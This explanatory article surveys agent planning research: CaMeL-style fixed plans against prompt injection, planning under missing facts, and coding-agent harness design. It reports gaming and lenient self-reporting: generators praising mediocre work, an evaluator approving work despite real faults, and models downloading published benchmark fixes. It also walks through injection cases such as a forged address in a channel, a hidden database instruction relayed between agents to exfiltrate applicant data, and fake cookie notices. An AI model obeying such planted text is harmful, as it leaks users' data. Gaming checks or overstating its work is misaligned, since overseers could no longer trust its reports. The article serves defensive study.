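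Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend fixing an agent's plan before it reads any outside data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the assistant can plan two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. A hostile calendar entry then can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email.

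CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, develops this idea into a full system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

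Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the budget to Bob, whose address is somewhere in a chat channel. A simplified program could be:

```python
messages = read_channel("general")
address = extract("Bob's email address", messages)  # quarantined model
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, body=budget)
```

An attacker has posted two sentences in the channel. One tells the assistant to delete all files, and the other gives the attacker's address as Bob's new one. The instruction to delete files has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model that reads the message can't call tools. But that model does extract the false address, so the program would send the budget to the attacker.

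To prevent this, CaMeL attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects these records and allows or blocks the call. A policy for emails could require the recipient to have permission to read the contents. The attacker doesn't have permission, so the interpreter blocks the email.

In CaMeL, someone must write and maintain a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025) warn that a company with hundreds of tools would have duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest strict checks only for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the company, and a simple confirmation for changes to the user's own files. They point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so it offers no protection if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request.

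### Checking every path before the program starts

CaMeL checks a tool call against its policies only when the program reaches that call, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's assistant that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only after the assistant has finished its analysis.

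Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a set of states and transitions before any tool runs. A model checker, which examines every possible path through them, then tests rules such as "approval always comes before disconnection". If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model revises its program. This resembles the loop with VAL, except that VAL follows a single sequence of actions and CaMeLoT covers all the branches of a program. Because CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, it can reject a safe plan.

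### Protection and lost usefulness

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. Tallam and Miller cite an early result that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, which its developers have since revised. They also note that using two models adds delay, which could exceed ten seconds if the quarantined model has to read ten emails. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower on AgentDojo than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, because the programs it writes are long.

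Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report results for newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They rebuilt AgentDojo so that an orchestrator agent receives the request and passes parts of it to specialised agents. They left out CaMeL's data policies, so the test measures only the protection that fixed plans provide. They tested each model on 949 combinations of a task and an attack.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
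|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models in the test. The loss was also smaller for these two on the rebuilt AgentDojo. Stronger models seem to be better at writing plans that work without seeing the data.

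Better models also resist attacks better without CaMeL, which weakens the case for using it. In this test, CaMeL made GPT-5.5 less useful and no more secure. However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people adapted their attacks to each model and succeeded against every leading one. A fixed plan blocks new steps however the attacker words the text, so it is most valuable where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

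### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues reproduced the problem with three agents running GPT-5.2. A user asked them to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants over Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

1. The database agent ran its query. Its privileged model never saw the result.
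2. The orchestrator's program had a quarantined model summarise the result. It then put the summary into a sentence, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the text.
3. The notification agent received the sentence as its user's request. Its privileged model read all of it, including the hidden instruction, and wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the data to the outside address.

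Every agent followed its own fixed plan, but untrusted text from one agent became a trusted request to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted data source, if users can make sufficiently varied requests.

The solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's program can use the data, but its privileged model never sees it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack succeeded against this version with any of the five models, but it lowered usefulness on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. The software's interpreter doesn't track every indirect influence, so a value that depends on an untrusted condition can still count as trusted.

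### What a fixed plan gives up

Most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent would have added the step. Some failures happened because a specialised agent couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the orchestrator's program continued anyway.

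The privileged model also needs information in advance about the format of each tool's output, since its program has to process the output without the model reading it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the descriptions of all the tools. A step-by-step agent can read the output directly.

A fixed plan can let the choice of steps depend on a document in two ways. The plan's author can write a branch for each foreseen possibility, or the program can pass the document to a restricted model that returns a value, such as an address or a yes or no. In the delivery example, a plan could include the branch "if a note on the door gives another address, deliver there", with a restricted model reading the note. If the note asks the driver to phone for a gate code, the plan fails unless it has a branch for phoning. A request such as "do what my landlord's email asks" leaves almost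 nothing to plan in advance, because the email determines the steps.

Foreseeing the possibilities takes a lot of work when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because windows, pop-ups and error messages can appear at any time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. The planner writes a program that repeatedly has another model describe the screen, checks the description against expected situations, and follows the matching branch.

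| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of each computer-use plan consists of alternatives that a given run never uses, yet the plans still missed many situations. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved as an ordinary agent, the version with a plan written in advance solved 28% in one attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts, though a user would need a way to tell which attempt had worked. Foerster and colleagues also tested a method that calls the planner again after each step but hides the tools' output from it. Its success over five attempts was similar, but it used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while the complete plan used about twice as many.

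Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches. Many plans include a step that closes cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advert as a cookie notice. The agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site while still following its plan. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped only some of these adverts. CaMeL's data policies are hard to apply here because the same click could close a notice on one page and delete a file on another.

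### A classical planner that orders several agents

In all these systems, a language model or a developer writes the plan. Daneshi and colleagues instead propose using a classical planner to order the work of several agents. In their travel-booking system, the planner decides the order of the bookings and an agent picks each flight or hotel. This lets the model make some of the judgements that CaMeL doesn't allow.

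The system shows the booking agent which later steps depend on its result, to make later conflicts less likely. The same agent books flights, hotels and taxis using different instructions, so a developer doesn't have to write a separate agent for each.

When a booking goes wrong, the system's response depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent booked nothing | Try again |
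| The agent booked something other than the planned item | Keep the booking and make a new plan around it |
| Two bookings clash, such as a taxi that arrives at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in | Remove the latest booking and make a new plan |

A second language-model agent updates the planner's facts after each booking. Daneshi and colleagues chose a language model for this because it can work with domain models written in different ways, but a mistake would give the planner false facts, as a misread scan does in CheckMate.

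Daneshi and colleagues built the system with Gemma 4 and Fast Downward as a demonstration and give no success rates, so there is no evidence yet that it works better than having a language model do the planning. It also can't recover when earlier bookings leave too little money for any remaining option. They suggest cancelling earlier bookings one by one until the rest of the trip fits the budget, but they haven't built this.

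## Planning when the agent does not know all the facts

An agent that starts without all the facts has to decide how far ahead to plan before it looks again. A longer plan needs fewer calls to the language model, but relies more on guesses and less on what the agent has seen. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) measures this trade-off.

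Classical planning can't make this choice because its three assumptions don't allow for facts that nobody knows yet, and an everyday request can violate all three.

### A payment request in AppWorld

Katz and colleagues take their examples from AppWorld, which Trivedi, Khot and colleagues (2024), in *AppWorld*, built from nine simulated apps with 457 functions that an agent can call. Suppose a user there asks an agent to pay all their friends through Venmo, a payment app. In PDDL, with predicates invented for this example, the action and the goal could be:

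```
(:action pay
  :parameters (?p - friend)
  :precondition (can-receive ?p)
  :effect (paid ?p))

(:goal (forall (?p - friend) (paid ?p)))
```

Here `can-receive` means that a person's account accepts payments, which the agent can find out only by calling the app.

If the problem file lists one friend, Ana, and nobody has looked up her account, the fact can-receive(ana) is missing and counts as false under the closed-world assumption. The planner then finds no possible action and reports that the task has no solution. This is correct given the file, but Ana's account may work.

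If the agent hasn't asked the app for the list of friends, the file contains none. The goal requires a payment to every friend in the file, so it already holds, and the planner returns a plan with no steps. VAL would accept this plan. If the app delivers the list in pages and the agent has read only one, the plan includes payments only to the friends on that page.

The obvious remedy is an action that asks the app, but nobody can write down its effects in advance.

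| What the agent lacks | Assumption this breaks | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| The app's answer about Ana's account | The starting state contains all the relevant facts | Reports that no plan exists |
| The list of friends | The set of objects is fixed before planning | Returns a plan with no steps |
| The result of a query it hasn't run | Each action has exactly the effects in its description | Can't plan past the query |

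### What the standard repairs cost

A planner can handle missing facts if it keeps track of what the agent knows. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) uses a belief state, which is the set of all states the world could be in. The domain model also includes sensing actions, which reveal whether a fact is true. For example, looking up Ana's account is a sensing action, and the agent can pay her only once it knows that the account accepts payments. Someone has to write the sensing actions, and the belief state can be large. With ten friends whose accounts may or may not work, it contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

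A conditional plan is a tree with a branch for every possible result of every sensing action. The agent can follow it to the end without planning again, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of facts. If each combination of working accounts has its own branch, the tree has 1,024 branches for ten friends and more than a million for twenty. A program that loops over the friends avoids this, as long as one payment doesn't affect the next.

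Replanning after every observation needs no tree, but it takes time. When a language model does the planning, the delay grows as the record it has to read gets longer. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in agents that navigate simulated homes. The agents completed every task, but 85.5% of the replanning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline. Shortening the text before each call cut this to 4.7%. Their controller can also skip calls by keeping a new plan for a minimum number of steps, unless the agent fails repeatedly.

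An agent can also guess the missing facts. Brafman and Shani's planner picks one state from the belief state and plans as if it were the real one, including sensing actions in the plan. When an observation contradicts the guess, the planner removes the states that no longer fit and plans again. If the belief state is complete, this method reaches any reachable goal under certain conditions, roughly that no step leads into a dead end. Paying the wrong person could lead to one.

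A language model can guess better than chance by using common knowledge, such as that plates are usually in kitchens. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores each guess as a hypothesis, along with the conditions under which a robot can check it. The planner heavily penalizes using an unchecked guess, so it schedules the check first. In one test, a user asked a robot for a zero-sugar drink. The robot guessed that there was one in the fridge, picked up a drink, saw that it was the wrong kind and found the right one on the kitchen island. The checks take extra steps, and the method works only if the language model makes the right guess within a limited number of attempts.

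### How far the agents in the October study planned

Huang and colleagues used two text environments with 100 problems each. In Coin Collector, nine rooms lie on a grid. The agent knows which room it is in and which room contains the coin, but not how the rooms connect. The shortest route averages about three moves. In some runs, the prompt also included ten statistics, such as that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases. The other environment is a simplified version of ALFWorld, a household simulator. The agent moves an object from one room to another without knowing the layout or where anything is. It gets no statistics, but it can guess that slippers are more likely to be in a wardrobe than on a bar cart.

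They tested two kinds of agent. A direct agent writes the actions itself. A PDDL agent writes both PDDL files, and a classical planner finds the steps. Each kind had several versions:

- The conservative version uses only the task description and its own observations. It plans as far as an intermediate point, such as an unexplored room, and then looks again.
- The aggressive version guesses every missing fact and plans all the way to the goal. It plans again only when the simulator rejects an action.
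- The hybrid version starts aggressively and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. In another hybrid, the model chooses freely between the two.

The table shows results for Coin Collector, averaged over three models: DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The hybrid rows are for the version with a set number of failures. Failed attempts and model calls are averages per problem.

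| Agent | Problems solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Direct, aggressive | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Direct, aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Direct, hybrid, with statistics | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| PDDL, conservative | 92% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| PDDL, aggressive | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| PDDL, aggressive, with statistics | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
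| PDDL, hybrid, with statistics | 90% | 1.8 | 4.1 |

The conservative direct agent looked again after almost every action. On problems whose shortest solution has three actions, it made 3.1 calls on average. Guessing saved few calls when the agent had no statistics and about 40% when it did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the conservative agents never received the statistics. An agent that used them only to decide which room to explore next might have done better than either version.

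The success rates are not very informative about the direct agents, because the task is easy. A simple program that always walked to the nearest unvisited room also found every coin, in 7.2 actions on average. With a complete map, the average is 4.1.

The two kinds of agent differed much more on ALFWorld. With DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, the direct agents solved 98% to 100% of the problems, while the PDDL agents solved 26% to 75%. The conservative PDDL agent also needed 21 calls per problem, compared with 5.8 for the conservative direct agent.

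A year earlier, writing PDDL had been an advantage. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu et al., 2025) introduced PDDLego+, the basis for the conservative PDDL agent. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, PDDLego+ solved 86% of the paper's Coin Collector problems and 38% of its ALFWorld problems. When o3-mini chose its own actions, it solved 52% and 5%. The environments in the October study were simpler, so better models explain only part of the reversal.

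The statistics also caused a problem for the PDDL agents. A PDDL file either contains a connection or it doesn't, so a connection that holds in 83% of cases becomes a certainty once the model writes it down. Choosing the most likely connection is sensible if the plan has to reach the goal, but a route that relies on three such guesses, if they are independent, has only a 57% chance of working. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes wrote down a likely connection even after observing that it didn't exist. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it listed the statistics under the heading "Common Sense Knowledge". Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems themselves, so they didn't measure how much harm inaccurate statistics would do.

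### The arithmetic of commitment

Suppose each step of a ten-step plan has a 5% chance of a surprise that breaks the plan. The plan has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of finishing without one. On average there are 0.5 surprises, so an agent that replans only after a failure makes about 1.5 plans, compared with ten for an agent that replans at every step.

The saving is worthwhile only if the surprises don't do too much damage. Let F be the damage from one surprise, measured in planning calls, and assume that an agent that looks before every step avoids it. With n steps and a probability p of a surprise at each, the costs are:

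- replanning at every step: n
- replanning only after a failure: 1 + np × (1 + F)

For ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of a surprise per step | Plan survives untouched | Plans made when replanning only after a failure | Replanning only after a failure is cheaper if F is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1.5 | 17 |
| 20% | 11% | 3 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 6 | 0.8 |

In Coin Collector, the aggressive direct agent without statistics made about 0.6 fewer calls per problem than the conservative one but had 2.8 more failed attempts. Guessing was therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a failure was worth less than about a fifth of a call. With statistics, the limit rose to about 1.2 calls. In the simulator, a rejected action changes nothing, so a failure only adds a call for a new plan. Paying the wrong person could do far more harm than extra calls. Huang and colleagues recommend guessing where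 the agent has reliable background knowledge and can easily undo a mistake, as on a familiar website, and caution where it can't, as in a laboratory.

This arithmetic assumes that the agent notices a surprise immediately. In Coin Collector, the simulator accepted a move if any room lay in that direction, even if it wasn't the room in the plan. The aggressive agents entered a wrong room this way in 20% of their planning rounds, and nearly all of these rounds ended with a rejected action later in the plan.

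A surprise also disrupts more of the plan when more later steps depend on the step it breaks. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) calculates the average number of steps put in doubt when one step breaks and every step is equally likely to be the one. In a single chain of ten steps, the average is 5.5, including the broken step. It falls to three for two separate chains of five, and to one for ten independent steps. Payments to ten friends are independent, so if Ana's payment fails, the agent can deal with it and keep the rest of the plan.

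Tewari concludes that an agent should repair a plan after limited damage and replan after extensive damage. If the damage is predictably extensive and a new plan is worth the effort, the agent should always replan and needn't measure the damage first. Replanning has another drawback when other people rely on the plan, for example when a traveller has already approved an itinerary. These results are mathematical, and Tewari checked them numerically but didn't test them on working agents.

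### When a formal model overrules good judgement

Suppose Ana messages the user that she has closed her Venmo account and would like a bank transfer. The only payment action in the domain model uses Venmo, so the planner finds no plan. A language model that read the message could make the transfer, or at least ask the user. CheckMate's library of attack steps restricts its language model in the same way.

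Another friend, Ben, writes that dinner was on him and he doesn't want the money. No predicate covers this, so the agent can't record it in the state, and the plan still includes paying him. The payment succeeds, so no error prompts the agent to replan.

A goal can also be too narrow. Suppose the user asks the agent to clear all open payment requests, and the goal says only that no request may remain open. The app lets users approve a request or decline it. If the agent must check the balance before approving a request, declining takes fewer steps, and the planner declines them all. The plan meets the stated goal, but the user's friends don't get their money.

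Xiao and colleagues' method fills some of these gaps. In their tests, planners that used only the original model consistently failed, while adding guesses and checks made many of the tasks solvable. Their robot learned what a microwave button does by guessing that each press added ten seconds, seeing that it added five, and changing its model. But the request has to name any missing concept. The system can tell from a request for a "zero-sugar drink" that it needs a predicate for sugar. Nothing in that request would lead it to add a predicate for whether the drink is past its date.

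An agent can also plan incorrectly when the model does not update the formal record. In Coin Collector, DeepSeek-Flash often copied the agent's starting room into each new problem file, although the latest observation named another room, so the planner planned from the wrong place. This error caused about 96% of the conservative PDDL agent's failed attempts with that model when the connections between rooms were hidden.

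### Agents that keep no formal record

Agents without a formal record make the opposite mistake of treating a guess as a checked fact. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, give an example from AppWorld. The user wanted to remind their roommates about Venmo requests unanswered for 30 days or more. The agent assumed that the roommates were the user's Venmo friends and reminded the wrong people. It could have found out who the roommates were from the contacts in the phone app.

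A domain model could require that a person be a known roommate before the agent sends them a reminder. The planner then could not have planned any reminders until the agent looked in the contacts. This works only if the language model keeps guesses out of the problem file. If it had written its assumption there, as the aggressive PDDL agents did with room connections, the planner would have planned the same reminders.

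Training can also reduce guessing. Chen and colleagues at Apple trained the model by trial and error on 24 kinds of task. Afterwards, it used "assuming" and related words about 30 times less often. It also submitted several blocks of code without waiting for results about six times less often. Its success rate on new tasks of normal difficulty rose from 39% to 71%.

Ordinary agents have improved a great deal since then. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent in 2024 completed 43% of 690 workplace tasks, while Claude Fable 5 completes 97.7%. The paper separately counts harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person. AppWorld's tests also check for unintended changes, but they run after the agent has finished, so in a real app they would detect a payment to the wrong person only after the money had gone.

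## Removing fixed structure from a coding agent

A harness that helps one model can slow down the next. In early 2026, Anthropic built a harness for writing whole applications, then removed parts of it as its models improved. Language models write the plan, carry it out and judge the result, without a symbolic planner, domain model or validator. The harness still tests two things that a planner provides: a plan from outside the acting agent, and an order of steps that the agent can't change.

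### Planner, generator and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) started from two weaknesses of coding agents that work for hours. The first was that they lost track of their work as their record of it grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also hurried to finish when it believed it was near the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. An earlier Anthropic harness handled this with context resets, in which a fresh agent took over from a written handover note. Compaction, which shortens the old agent's record to a summary, had not been enough for that model.

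The second weakness was that agents praised their own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate critic model was also lenient, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make that model sceptical than to make the builder critical of itself.

The new harness therefore had three agents:

- The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
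- The generator builds the application in fixed stages, called sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification.
- The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades the sprint.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished and how to test it. One sprint, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

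The evaluator checks the work as VAL checks a formal plan, but its judgements can be wrong. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its prompt before its judgements were reasonable.

Rajasekaran prompted the planner to be ambitious about the product but leave detailed technical decisions open. A wrong detail in the specification would have spread to all the code that depended on it, much as a missing precondition affects every plan in a domain. The generator could make these decisions later, when it had read more of the code.

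### A working game at over twenty times the price

The first test was to build a program for making retro video games, with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games. Claude Opus 4.5 built it once as a single agent and once with the full harness. BestHub's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development*, an article about the experiment, lists the times and costs.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
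|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | about $9 | about $200 |
| Scope | the features in the request | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Result | characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls | a game that Rajasekaran could play |

The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the code that connected the characters to the game was faulty, and the fault wasn't visible on the screen. The harness's version still had flaws, such as a character that sank into a platform and a wall too high to jump over.

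The comparison used one run of each method on one request, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The harness also attempted a much larger program, so the price ratio doesn't compare the cost of the same work. For $200, a user could have run the single agent about 22 times, and one of those attempts might have produced a working game. Rajasekaran doesn't report a comparison at equal cost.

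### Which parts went and which stayed

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that the assumption may be wrong or go out of date. Rajasekaran first cut the harness radically while also adding new ideas. The result was worse than the original, and it was hard to tell which of the removed parts had mattered. After that, Rajasekaran removed one part at a time.

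| Part | Reason for having it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish near its limit | Gone with Opus 4.5, which largely stopped doing this |
| Sprints | The model needed its work in small pieces | Gone with Opus 4.6, which built for over two hours without them |
| Planner | The generator attempted too little on its own | Still there |
| Evaluator | The generator overlooked its own faults | Still there, but it tests at the end and not after every sprint |

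Without the planner, the generator began coding straight from the request and produced an application with fewer features. So the outside plan was still useful for setting the goal, but Opus 4.6 could work out by itself the order of steps that a classical planner would compute.

The evaluator's value depended on the task. With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to the limit of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator found faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably, and on those parts the evaluator only added cost. It still helped with the parts that remained difficult.

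The simplified harness then built a program for recording and mixing music in a web browser. The run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70. In its first round of feedback, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second, it found that the record button didn't capture sound. According to Anthropic, the finished program was far from professional, but it had a working mixer and timeline, and its built-in agent could set a tempo, write a melody and add drums on request. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was less useful for judging the music.

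The lower bill doesn't show how much the simplification saved, because the application and the model had also changed. The music program was also never run with a single agent.

A second Anthropic post, *Agent Harness Design* (2026), describes the old context resets as "dead weight" and warns that such leftovers can hold a model back. Its figures suggest that the resets became unnecessary because newer models were better at choosing what to remember. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for summaries of its earlier work. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

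### The same model in different harnesses

Anthropic changed the model and the harness at about the same time, so its account can't fully separate their effects. Other researchers have kept the model fixed and changed only the harness.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require searching the web, reading files and combining the results. Each model attempted each question three times in three harnesses. The first was ReAct, the ordinary step-by-step loop. The second had a planner, an actor and a rater that could send the work back, which resembles Anthropic's design. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, and a fresh session of the same model carried it out.

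The table shows the share of correct answers on the harder questions, excluding attempts affected by a software fault in the connection to the Claude models.

| Model | Step by step | Planner, actor and rater | Complete plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
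| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Before running the tests, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most from a better harness.

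Some of these gaps may come from the tools, since the step-by-step harness had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The last two columns are a cleaner comparison because those harnesses had the same tools. In those columns, the choice of harness hardly mattered for Opus, but a complete plan helped Gemini and halved Haiku's score. Haiku also did badly with a complete plan on the easier questions, scoring 23% against 46% step by step. A weak model that has to follow its own early plan can't correct the mistakes in it. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning turned off, so structure may have helped partly by replacing thinking that the models would normally do.

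Results for coding look different at first. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. Depending on the harness, GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of the issues, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%. Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far larger system.

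Guo and colleagues warn that these scores come from different sources, with different model versions, reasoning settings and numbers of attempts. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended reasoning and 74.4% with medium reasoning, a gap three times as large as the one between the two harnesses.

The survey also contains evidence that harnesses still matter for newer models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks through a command line, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in one harness and 76.4% in another. Among 20 models with results from at least three harnesses, the typical gap between best and worst was 13.6 points. These scores come from a public leaderboard, and the teams that submitted them chose their own prompts and settings.

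### Comparing a new harness with a second run

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so some of the difference between two harnesses' results is due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this by running the same model in the same harness again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They cut off internet access because, in early runs, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix.

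On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same harness twice. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, solved 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

A single run can be misleading. On the larger set of easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses in its first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

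Some effects were real but specific to one combination of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others, apparently because it doesn't ask the model to continue a response that was cut off for length. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports a similar reversal with a single model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own harness was 9 points behind a neutral one on tasks in existing code but 23.7 points ahead on programming-contest problems.

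Cost also depended on the combination of model and harness. The most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5 and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The smallest harness wasn't always the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash took more steps in mini-SWE-agent and used more tokens overall.

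All three harnesses let the model choose its next step, and none has an independent evaluator or a fixed sequence of stages, so comparing them gives little evidence about the structure that Rajasekaran removed. SWE-bench tasks also come with a problem description and tests that define success, while Anthropic's agents had to work out what to build from one sentence.

### Task lists and ready-made tools

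Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, removed individual parts from a harness they had built for the study. One was a task list, which the model writes at the start and updates as it works. Another was a set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, without which the model had to do everything through the shell. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the average cost per task.

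| Model | Full harness | Without the task list | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3, 30 billion parameters | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3, 120 billion | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3, 550 billion | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

As models improve, the main benefit of the task list can shift from better results to lower cost. For the smallest model, the list almost doubled the success rate and cut the share of runs that ended before the model had edited any file from 69% to 28%. For the two strongest models, it made little difference to accuracy but cut the cost by about 30%, mainly because they took fewer steps to check work they had already finished.

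The same pattern holds for ready-made tools in the Nemotron models. The smallest needed them, while the largest did slightly better without them at about half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one shell command. Mistral was an exception. With the full harness, it was as accurate as the largest Nemotron model, but it lost 23 points without the tools, and a third of its shell-only runs ended without an edit. Whether a model needs the tools therefore depends on how it learned to work as well as how capable it is.

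Forcing agents that run on small models to behave in a certain way has mostly made little difference. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested models with 9 and 4 billion parameters. Removing enforcement rules, such as a compulsory check halfway through, usually had no measurable effect. The exception was a compulsory check before finishing, which helped the smaller model on new tasks. Removing a file of lessons from earlier runs lowered both models' scores, and the smaller model also did worse without the tools that the evolution process had created for it.

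### Models that learn one harness's habits

A model can also come to depend on a particular harness. Developers often train open models further on recorded runs of successful agents, and most of these recordings come from OpenHands. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested such models in four harnesses. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by two of these models and by the models they started from.

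| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
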